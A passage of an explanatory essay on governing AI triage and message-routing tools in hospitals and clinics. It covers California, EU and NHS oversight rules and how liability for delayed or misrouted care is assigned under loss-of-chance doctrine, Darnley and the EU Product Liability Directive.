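The California Nurses Association, which sponsored AB 1979, originally wanted a much broader restriction. A fact sheet from its parent union, National Nurses United, describes a ban on AI for any activity that needs a licensed professional's judgement, including patient assessments and hand-offs between staff. Read literally, that would prohibit a tool that recommends an acuity level, even if the nurse made the final choice. Hospitals, health plans and technology companies objected that the bill's definition of AI could cover tools already in wide use. After amendments, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association's position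 as neutral.

The union's main demand on overrides failed when the governor vetoed a second bill, AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against staff for following or rejecting the software's output. According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), the bill would also have required clinics to notify staff of their authority to override. The governor objected that its standard of proof was impractical and that the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such disputes. Those are reasonable objections to the method of enforcement, but they don't apply to the notice, which would cost very little. Nurses don't have much of a right to override the software if they think that too many overrides will count against them.

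Unions are also pursuing these powers through contracts. About 10,500 nurses at two New York hospital systems ratified contracts with AI protections in February 2026 (Associated Press, *Nurses and New York hospital system reach a tentative deal to end*, 2026), and Pittsburgh nurses won a similar deal in November (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026). National Nurses United doesn't reject AI altogether (Mills Rodrigo, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, 2026). But the union has an interest in protecting jobs and hospitals have an interest in reducing labor costs, so neither should choose the cut-off alone.

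### Overriding and stopping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with overriding and stopping more directly than the American laws do. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. The overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and to remain aware of automation bias.

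The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell affected workers before using the system.

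Neither article assigns the cut-off to anyone. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, so a developer can fix the cut-off in them or allow a range. It would be better if the instructions had to state how many urgent cases the software misses at each permitted setting.

A hospital might have to tell its nurses, but not its patients, that it uses an acuity recommender. Article 26 of the Act requires hospitals to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only if the system is one referred to in Annex III. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an acuity recommender that is high-risk because it is a medical device does not fall under Annex III.

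### England's clinical safety officers

In England, a named person has a formal role before and after a tool goes live. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, require each side to manage clinical risks and appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration. If a hospital is considering a message router, its officer can ask how the tool handles a refill request that also mentions a symptom, and the developer's officer should be able to answer.

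The system is weaker in practice. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* covers research on 14,848 digital technologies in NHS organisations, of which 70% had no documented safety assurance and 17% were fully assured. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* adds that 211 organisations replied, with an average of 1.1 full-time safety officer posts each. That is about 64 technologies per post, or three to four working days a year for each technology.

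The standards are also old, and Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, argues that they assume software behaves consistently and that testing reveals all its risks. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that focus groups found gaps in their coverage of AI and wanted clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. Health bodies only have to "have regard to" the standards, though recent changes in the law allow future versions to be binding on them and on IT suppliers.

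### Voluntary guidance and usage policies

The closest American equivalent is guidance on AI published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It says hospitals should set up formal governance teams (HAP, *5 Fast Facts*, 2025) and have policies for local validation and monitoring (24x7). It also covers voluntary reporting of safety events (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*). The guidance is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*), but it could gain force if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation.

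AI developers set their own limits through usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars customers from using its models to give tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 treats healthcare decisions as high-risk and requires a qualified professional to review the output before it reaches a consumer. A clinic might breach these terms if its message router used such a model to tell patients directly that their symptoms could wait. But the terms are part of a contract with the developer, so a patient can't normally enforce them. They also restrict customers more than they restrict the developers' own products, since OpenAI's ChatGPT Health answers patients with no professional in between.

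### A ladder of authority

A hospital can give a tool some authority without letting it run by itself. It can extend that authority in steps, requiring stronger evidence as people become less likely to catch a mistake.

| What the software may do | What could go wrong | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Show a label on a case that staff will read anyway | Staff accept a wrong label | A silent-mode test on the hospital's own cases, with results for different groups of patients |
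| Reorder a queue | Missed patients wait longer | Waiting times for flagged and unflagged patients, including the longest waits |
| Route a case to a particular team | The people who would spot the error never see the case | Random audits of low-priority cases, linked to later diagnoses |
| Close a case without a person | Nobody looks again | Follow-up of patients whose cases it would have closed, preferably in a randomised trial |

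The last step, letting software close messages, needs far more data than the others. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 closed messages hides an emergency, a clinic would have to follow up 30,000 of them and find no emergencies, according to the rule of three (3 divided by the number checked). At 200 messages a day, that takes 150 days. Most clinics should therefore let software close only cases with no clinical content, such as a cancelled appointment.

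Existing tools don't follow this order. Acuity recommenders, which have some of the better evidence, only show a label. A consumer chatbot that tells someone to stay at home in effect closes the case, and no trial has shown that this is safe.

### Who holds each power over a message router

The clinic with 1,100 messages a day could divide the powers like this.

| Power | Holder | Limits |
|---|---|---|
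| Permit the router | A safety committee of doctors, nurses, managers and patients | Six months at a time, for listed types of message |
| Set the cut-off | The same committee, which chooses a *k* of 20 | Within the range the developer has tested |
| Let it act without a person | The medical director, on the committee's advice | It may send any message to the duty nurse, and refill or booking requests without symptoms to other inboxes. It may not close a message or tell a patient to wait |
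| Override a label | Any member of staff can raise the urgency, but only a nurse or doctor can lower it | Nobody has to justify raising it |
| Suspend the router | The duty nurse or the medical director | Only the medical director can restart it |

Under these rules, if the router detects the chest tightness in the woman's request for tablets, the message can't go only to the pharmacy. If the router scores it below the cut-off, a nurse, not the front desk, decides whether she can wait. If the router doesn't detect the symptom, the pharmacist who opens the message can still send it to the duty nurse without anyone's approval.

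The clinic also needs a rule for when to stop using the router. Suppose a nurse audits 300 low-priority messages every ten days, and the clinic suspends the router if four or more were urgent. If the router missed the expected five urgent messages a day, chance alone would lead to a suspension after about 7% of audits, or once every five months. If it deteriorated and missed 15 a day, each audit would have about a two-thirds chance of leading to a suspension. The clinic should also run a new silent-mode test after a developer's update, because the old results came from a different model.

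Stopping the router is only realistic if the clinic can manage without it. Skimming 1,100 messages at 15 seconds each takes more than four and a half hours, so somebody must be available to do it. Otherwise, the duty nurse will hesitate to stop the router because she would be left with an unsorted inbox.

### Whether stricter control delays care

Requiring a person to approve every label would delay care. In this clinic, a nurse would spend those four and a half hours a day on approvals, and a message about chest tightness could wait behind hundreds of refill requests. Another Californian bill, SB 903, would have required professionals to review and approve AI decisions in psychotherapy, including triage. The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports a similar objection from the bill's opponents, that clinicians would have to sign off on even routine activity. The governor vetoed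 the bill as too broad.

This is a good argument against having a person approve everything, but it doesn't apply to the division of powers above. The router can send a message to the duty nurse immediately, and a person has to act only before a message about a symptom is left to wait. The extra work is limited to the cases where a mistake would be hardest to notice.

Testing before launch can also delay replies to urgent messages. If the router would move 15 urgent messages a day forward and five back, a 60-day silent-mode test leaves 900 urgent messages waiting longer than they would with the router, and spares 300 from being pushed back. Before the test, nobody knows whether the real numbers are this favourable. The clinic can limit the delays by keeping the silent test short and then showing the labels for a random half of messages, as the Swedish dispatch centres did with their risk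 scores. Some patients would benefit straight away, and the clinic would find out whether the labels get urgent patients an earlier reply.

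## Who answers for harm from delay or misrouting

Suppose a clinic's router sends the message from the woman with chest tightness to the pharmacy, nobody notices the symptom until late afternoon, and she dies that night of a clot in her lung. To win damages for negligence, her family has to prove that the clinic owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused her death, and that the death led to losses a court can compensate.

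A clinic will rarely dispute that it owed its own patient a duty of care. Breach is harder to prove, because even careful nurses undertriage some patients and a wrong label is not negligent in itself. The family has to show that somebody chose, set up, supervised or used the router carelessly. Causation is often harder still. Because the clot itself made her ill, the family must show that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome, not only that she got worse while her message waited.

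### A chance of survival cut from 60% to 45%

Suppose the medical experts agree that she had a 60% chance of survival if the clinic had sent her to hospital that morning, and that the delay cut it to 45%. English courts decide what would have happened on the balance of probabilities, so her family receives full damages if the delay more likely than not caused her death, and nothing for the death otherwise.

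Any judgment about whether the family wins has to take into account that the patient died. Her 60% chance of survival alone would suggest that they win, because she would probably have survived. The table shows what would happen to 100 patients like her, assuming that delay never helps anyone.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Survive even with the delay | 45 |
| Survive only if treated promptly | 15 |
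| Die even if treated promptly | 40 |

With the delay, 55 of the 100 die, and 15 of those deaths are due to the delay. We know that she is one of the 55, so the probability that the delay killed her is 15/55, or 27%. If a delay cuts the chance of survival from *a* to *b*, then:

**Probability that the delay caused a death = (a − b)/(1 − b)**

For a patient who started with a 60% chance, this exceeds 50% only if the delay cut her chance to below 20%.

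Judges tend to explain the rule with a simpler case, in which the patient's chance falls to zero. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, Chief Justice Marshall of Massachusetts contrasts a patient whose chance falls from 51% to zero, and whose family recovers everything, with one whose chance falls from 49% to zero, and whose family recovers nothing. When *b* is zero, the formula gives *a*, so the starting chance is the right number to use. After a triage error, however, late treatment often still helps some patients, and using the starting chance is then a mistake. The family's lawyer would stress the 60% and the clinic's lawyer the 27%. Evidence about the woman herself, such as a scan showing the size of the clot, could matter more than either figure.

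### Paying for the lost chance

The leading English case is *Gregg v. Scott* (Nicholls, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2005). A doctor negligently told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was a lymphoma, and his treatment started nine months late. His chance of surviving for ten years without the disease fell from 42% to 25%. He could not prove that prompt treatment would probably have cured him, so he sought compensation for the reduced chance. The House of Lords refused by three votes to two (Stevens, 2005).

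Lord Nicholls, who dissented, argued that losing a 45% prospect of recovery is as real a loss as losing a 55% one, and that a doctor's duty to a patient with a 45% prospect would be empty if the law gave no remedy for losing it. Lady Hale, in the majority, gave the example of a lost leg worth £100,000 in damages. Under the usual rule, a patient who probably would have kept the leg gets the full sum. If courts compensated patients for lost chances instead, a patient who had a 90% chance of keeping the leg would get only £90,000, while one who had a 20% chance would get £20,000 even though the doctor probably made no difference to the outcome. If claimants could choose between the two rules, defendants would nearly always have to pay something. She also expected that compensating for lost chances would make expert evidence more complex and settlements less predictable.

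Her opinion allows smaller claims. If earlier treatment would have postponed a patient's decline, or if the delay caused extra pain, the patient can recover damages for that. A woman who survives her clot could therefore claim for a day of avoidable breathlessness even if she can't prove the delay caused lasting damage.

Massachusetts took the other view in 2008. By then, according to Marshall, most states that had considered the question had accepted some form of compensation for a lost chance. The state's model jury instructions, *Loss of Chance* (2022), set out the calculation. If full damages for the woman's death would be $1 million, the jury subtracts 45% from 60% and awards 15% of the total, or $150,000. The family can recover for the death or for the lost chance, but not both.

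In *Renzi v. Paredes* (Marshall, 2008), a companion case that closely resembles our patient's, a radiologist misread a mammogram. An expert testified that the delay cut Mary Jane Renzi's chance of surviving ten years from 58% to 30%. The jury found that the radiologist's negligence had not caused her death but had deprived her of a substantial chance of survival. Those findings are consistent, because the formula gives a 40% probability that such a delay caused a death, which is below half. The court held that her family could recover for the lost chance, but ordered a new trial on the amount because nobody had told the jury to award only a proportion.

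The Massachusetts method is fairer than an all-or-nothing rule, but it can undercompensate. If the families of all 55 patients who died each received $150,000, they would get $8.25 million in total for 15 deaths valued at $15 million. Each family would need about $273,000 for the awards to match the harm.

Neither rule offers much remedy for the small delays that a worklist flag causes other patients. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate for stroke which implies that a 20-minute delay would harm about 5% of the patients it affects. None of the delayed patients could show that the delay probably harmed them, and a claim for 5% of the damages might not cover the cost of the experts.

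### A receptionist in Croydon

*Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (Lloyd-Jones, 2018), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a harmful delay in which no clinician had assessed the patient. On 17 May 2010, an attacker hit Michael Darnley on the head. His headache got worse, and a friend drove him to the emergency department at Mayday Hospital in Croydon, arriving at 8.26 pm. Both men told the receptionist that Darnley was really unwell and needed urgent attention. She told him that he would have to wait up to four or five hours. When he said that he felt about to collapse, she replied that if he did, he would be treated as an emergency.

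In fact, a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes, the normal procedure for a head injury. Not knowing this, he left after 19 minutes without telling anyone and went to his mother's house. His condition deteriorated at about 9.30 pm. An ambulance brought him back at 10.38 pm, a CT scan showed a large bleed inside his skull, and surgeons at another hospital operated at 1 am. He has permanent brain damage and severe paralysis on his left side.

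The trial judge found that Darnley would have stayed if he had known about the 30 minutes, that he would then have collapsed in hospital, and that with earlier surgery he would have recovered almost fully. The judge also found it foreseeable that a patient told to expect a wait of several hours might leave. He still dismissed the claim, holding that receptionists had no duty to protect patients from the consequences of leaving and that the decision to go was Darnley's own. The Court of Appeal agreed by two votes to one. One judge in the majority feared creating a new kind of liability for hospitals, and the other feared that hospitals would stop telling patients about waiting times.

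All five Supreme Court judges ruled for Darnley. A hospital that runs an emergency department already has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure the people who come to it, and Lord Lloyd-Jones held that this includes taking care not to give them misleading information that could foreseeably cause physical injury. The duty began when the receptionist booked Darnley in. Because the hospital owed the duty, it made no difference whether a doctor or a receptionist gave the information.

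Because the speaker was a receptionist, the court expected only what an averagely competent and well-informed emergency receptionist would do, and it accepted that nobody could give each patient an exact waiting time. But both receptionists on duty knew the 30-minute procedure, and the hospital offered no reason why Darnley wasn't told about it. His departure did not break the chain of causation, because it was foreseeable and partly due to what he had been told. Thomas (2018), in *Supreme Court rules that hospital receptionist owes a duty of care*, points out that the judgment leaves open whether a court could reduce a patient's damages for carelessness in leaving.

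The hospital was liable only for the misleading answer, not for the priority it gave Darnley. The trial judge had found that he did not qualify for the fast track and that 19 minutes without seeing a nurse was acceptable.

### When software gives the answer

If a hospital replaced the receptionist with a screen or a chatbot, it would probably owe patients the same duty, since the duty does not depend on who passes on the information. A display that was wrong by an hour on a chaotic night might not be negligent, but one that showed the wait for a doctor and left out the triage nurse would repeat the mistake made at Croydon for every patient who read it.

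The standard a court would apply is less clear. There is no program of average competence to use for comparison, so a court would more likely examine whether the hospital's staff tested the display, noticed complaints and corrected it.

*Darnley* applies less directly to an urgency label that the patient never sees. Our patient received no information from the router, so her family would have to rely on the clinic's ordinary duty to handle her message with reasonable care. If the clinic had sent an automatic reply promising an answer within two working days, the case would be closer to *Darnley*, especially if the reply led her to wait instead of calling an ambulance.

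A chatbot company has the best argument that it owes no duty, because it never booked her in as a patient. A court would have to decide whether to extend the existing duty by analogy. Lloyd-Jones discusses a possible comparison, *Kent v Griffiths*, in which a call handler gave misleading assurances that an ambulance would arrive shortly. The Court of Appeal held the ambulance service liable, partly because without them the patient could have travelled another way. Our patient could similarly argue that she would have gone to hospital if the chatbot had not told her to rest. The company would reply that, unlike the ambulance service, it had accepted no responsibility. If a court found a duty, a disclaimer would not be a complete defence in the UK, where businesses can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

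### Clinicians, hospitals and developers

Courts compare a clinician with a reasonably competent colleague. A nurse may well be negligent if she accepts a suggested triage level of 3 for a patient who is grey and sweating, but she is not negligent if a patient's message never reached her inbox. Employers normally pay damages for their employees' negligence, though the nurse may still face a complaint to her regulator.

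A hospital or clinic can also be at fault in its own right. It may have bought a message-routing tool without testing it, ignored an audit or left an inbox unmonitored at weekends. These failures may explain the delay better than anything the nurse did, but they are harder for a family to discover because the evidence is in contracts, settings and rotas.

In the United States, state law governs most claims against developers. A patient can often sue the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts.

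FDA clearance gives developers limited protection from lawsuits. The strictest form of FDA approval blocks many state-law claims, but the 510(k) route, which most tools that flag urgent scans use, generally does not. Developers can also invoke the "learned intermediary" rule as a defence, which lets the maker of a medical product meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. The rule makes sense for a tool that recommends an urgency level to a nurse. It makes much less sense for one that routes a message away from the nurse, and a consumer chatbot has no clinician between it and the patient.

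### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has made it easier to sue developers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024) counts software, including AI, as a product. A patient must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A routing tool that a clinic installed in 2025 therefore stays under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software, unless a later update changes it enough to count as a new product.

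A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. One missed urgent message doesn't prove a defect, because no router catches them all. A family would have a stronger case if the router missed far more urgent messages than its developer had stated, or regularly missed symptoms mentioned in refill requests. If a flag delays other patients' scans, the developer can argue that the software did what it was designed to do.

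Patients can rarely examine the software, so the Directive lets a court order the developer to disclose evidence. The National Law Review's *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive* (2024) highlights the Directive's presumption of defectiveness in certain circumstances. These include a developer's failure to disclose evidence and a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. A court can also presume causation if the software was defective and the damage is of a kind such a defect typically causes. That would help our patient's family, although the developer could try to rebut the presumption with the 27% figure.

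For patients, the main uncertainty in the Directive is whether it covers a chatbot's advice, because it does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that "rest at home" is also just information. The better view is probably that the product is the software, which assesses symptoms as a printed column can't, but the court has not decided this.

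The Directive generally doesn't make hospitals liable unless they substantially modify the software, for instance by retraining it. It doesn't apply in Great Britain, where it is unclear whether product liability law covers software sold on its own.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

In many American malpractice cases, a jury decides whether the clinician was negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists sued by patients for missing an abnormality, which was a brain bleed in one of the two cases. Participants were more likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had detected the abnormality than when it had also missed it, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Telling participants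 how often the AI was wrong made them judge the radiologist less harshly, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports.

A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the way a radiologist works affects how people judge a mistake. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The patient's outcome and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes longer but should reduce legal liability.

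The participants read short descriptions of invented cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and decide together. The cases also concerned diagnosis, not triage. But if people judge triage the same way, staff are legally safest when they agree with the software, which gives them another reason to follow its label even when it is wrong.

The error rate would be important evidence in such a case. About four in five alerts in the Danish cardiac arrest trial were false, so a dispatcher who ignored every alert would usually have been right, but a jury would be judging a call in which the alert was correct.

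### Clinicians as liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. That person protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Writers on medical AI similarly call clinicians "liability sinks". A triage nurse's name is on the urgency level, although she didn't build the model, set its cut-off or decide how many patients she would see that hour.

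Defenders of professional responsibility reply that it gives staff a reason to check carefully. A nurse who didn't have to answer for each urgency level might approve whatever the screen shows instead of looking at the patient. Patients also need someone who can explain what happened.

Judges disagree about how much fear of being sued improves care. In *Gregg v. Scott*, Lady Hale wrote that doctors are motivated far more by the wish and professional duty to do their best for patients than by legal consequences. In *Matsuyama*, Marshall argued that a rule shielding whole areas of medicine from liability fails to deter negligence. The experiment with two readings suggests that liability can encourage a visible check, but it does not show that the check catches more errors.

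Holding a nurse responsible can make her check more carefully only if she has the time and information to check. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for a patient she examined. If she had 15 seconds to approve an urgency label, or never saw the message, blaming her does not help the next patient and gives the hospital less reason to change the system.

### Shared liability, control and no-fault compensation

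Under one form of shared liability, the patient can collect full damages from any liable defendant, and the defendants then divide the cost. The trial judge in *Renzi* applied this to the radiologist and his practice, after deducting the $1.5 million that another doctor had already paid to settle. This approach spares the family from working out who was most at fault. But a developer's contract may require the hospital to cover the developer's losses, which would leave the hospital paying the developer's share as well as its own.

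Another proposal is to divide the cost according to who controlled the part that failed.

| What went wrong | Who had control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The router missed symptoms more often than its documents stated | Developer | Test results for that version, and the clinic's audits |
| A manager raised the cut-off beyond the tested range | Clinic | A dated log of settings |
| Nobody covered the inbox on Friday evening | Clinic | The rota, and the time when staff opened the message |
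| A nurse lowered a correct label after reading the message | Nurse, with the clinic as her employer | The original label, the override and what her screen showed |

Assigning liability by control gives each party a reason to fix what it can. But several parts often fail together, and a family should not have to wait years for a clinic and a developer to settle their shares. The two proposals work well together. The parties would share liability towards the patient, then divide the bill according to what each controlled.

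No-fault schemes pay injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand's scheme covers injuries from treatment, including a failure to treat someone in time. Such a scheme could compensate a patient whom a well-tested router missed, even if nobody was negligent, and staff might be more willing to report errors. But it still has to establish that the delay caused the injury, so it doesn't solve the problem of the 60% and the 45%. It also gives developers and hospitals less financial reason to prevent errors, unless those with more errors pay more into the fund.

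### Investigations, lawsuits and the records they need

Investigations often reveal more about a triage failure than lawsuits do, because they are not limited to finding someone liable. William Mead, a one-year-old in Cornwall, died of sepsis in December 2014 after doctors and the NHS 111 telephone service had missed how ill he was. NHS England's investigation found that the software guiding the call adviser was too crude to pick up the warning signs, and that a doctor taking the call would probably have recognised the urgency. The software was a scripted set of questions, not modern AI, and it was one of several failures, so the death fits more than one row of the table above.

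Coroners in England, like HSSIB's investigators, do not decide who is liable, but they must write to organisations that could prevent similar deaths. Those organisations have 56 days to respond. A coroner can uncover a triage error only if somebody tells them that software was involved, which is unlikely when the record contains only a late reply.

The best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies concern people in crisis. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California for negligence and for selling a defective product. OpenAI denies responsibility. The parents had his conversations with ChatGPT, so the dispute is mainly about the effect of those conversations rather than their content. A patient whose clinic used AI to route messages has no such transcript.

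In *Darnley*, neither receptionist remembered the conversation, and the judge relied on the friend's account. A clinic that uses software can keep much better evidence:

- the message and any medical record data that the router received
- the version of the router, its score, the cut-off at that moment and the resulting label
- the inbox that received the message, and when each member of staff opened it
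- any override, and what the person making it could see
- the other messages in the queue and the order in which staff answered them.

With these records, an expert can run the same version on the same message and test whether a different cut-off would have sent it to the duty nurse. A language model may need many runs because its answer to the same message can vary. Some patients waited because the software moved others ahead of them. Their own records contain no error, so the last item on the list matters for them.

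The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for liability claims, because the Product Liability Directive gives patients three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital could therefore lawfully delete the log before a family knows that an AI router was involved. Hospitals should keep the record of each label for as long as they keep the patient's medical notes.
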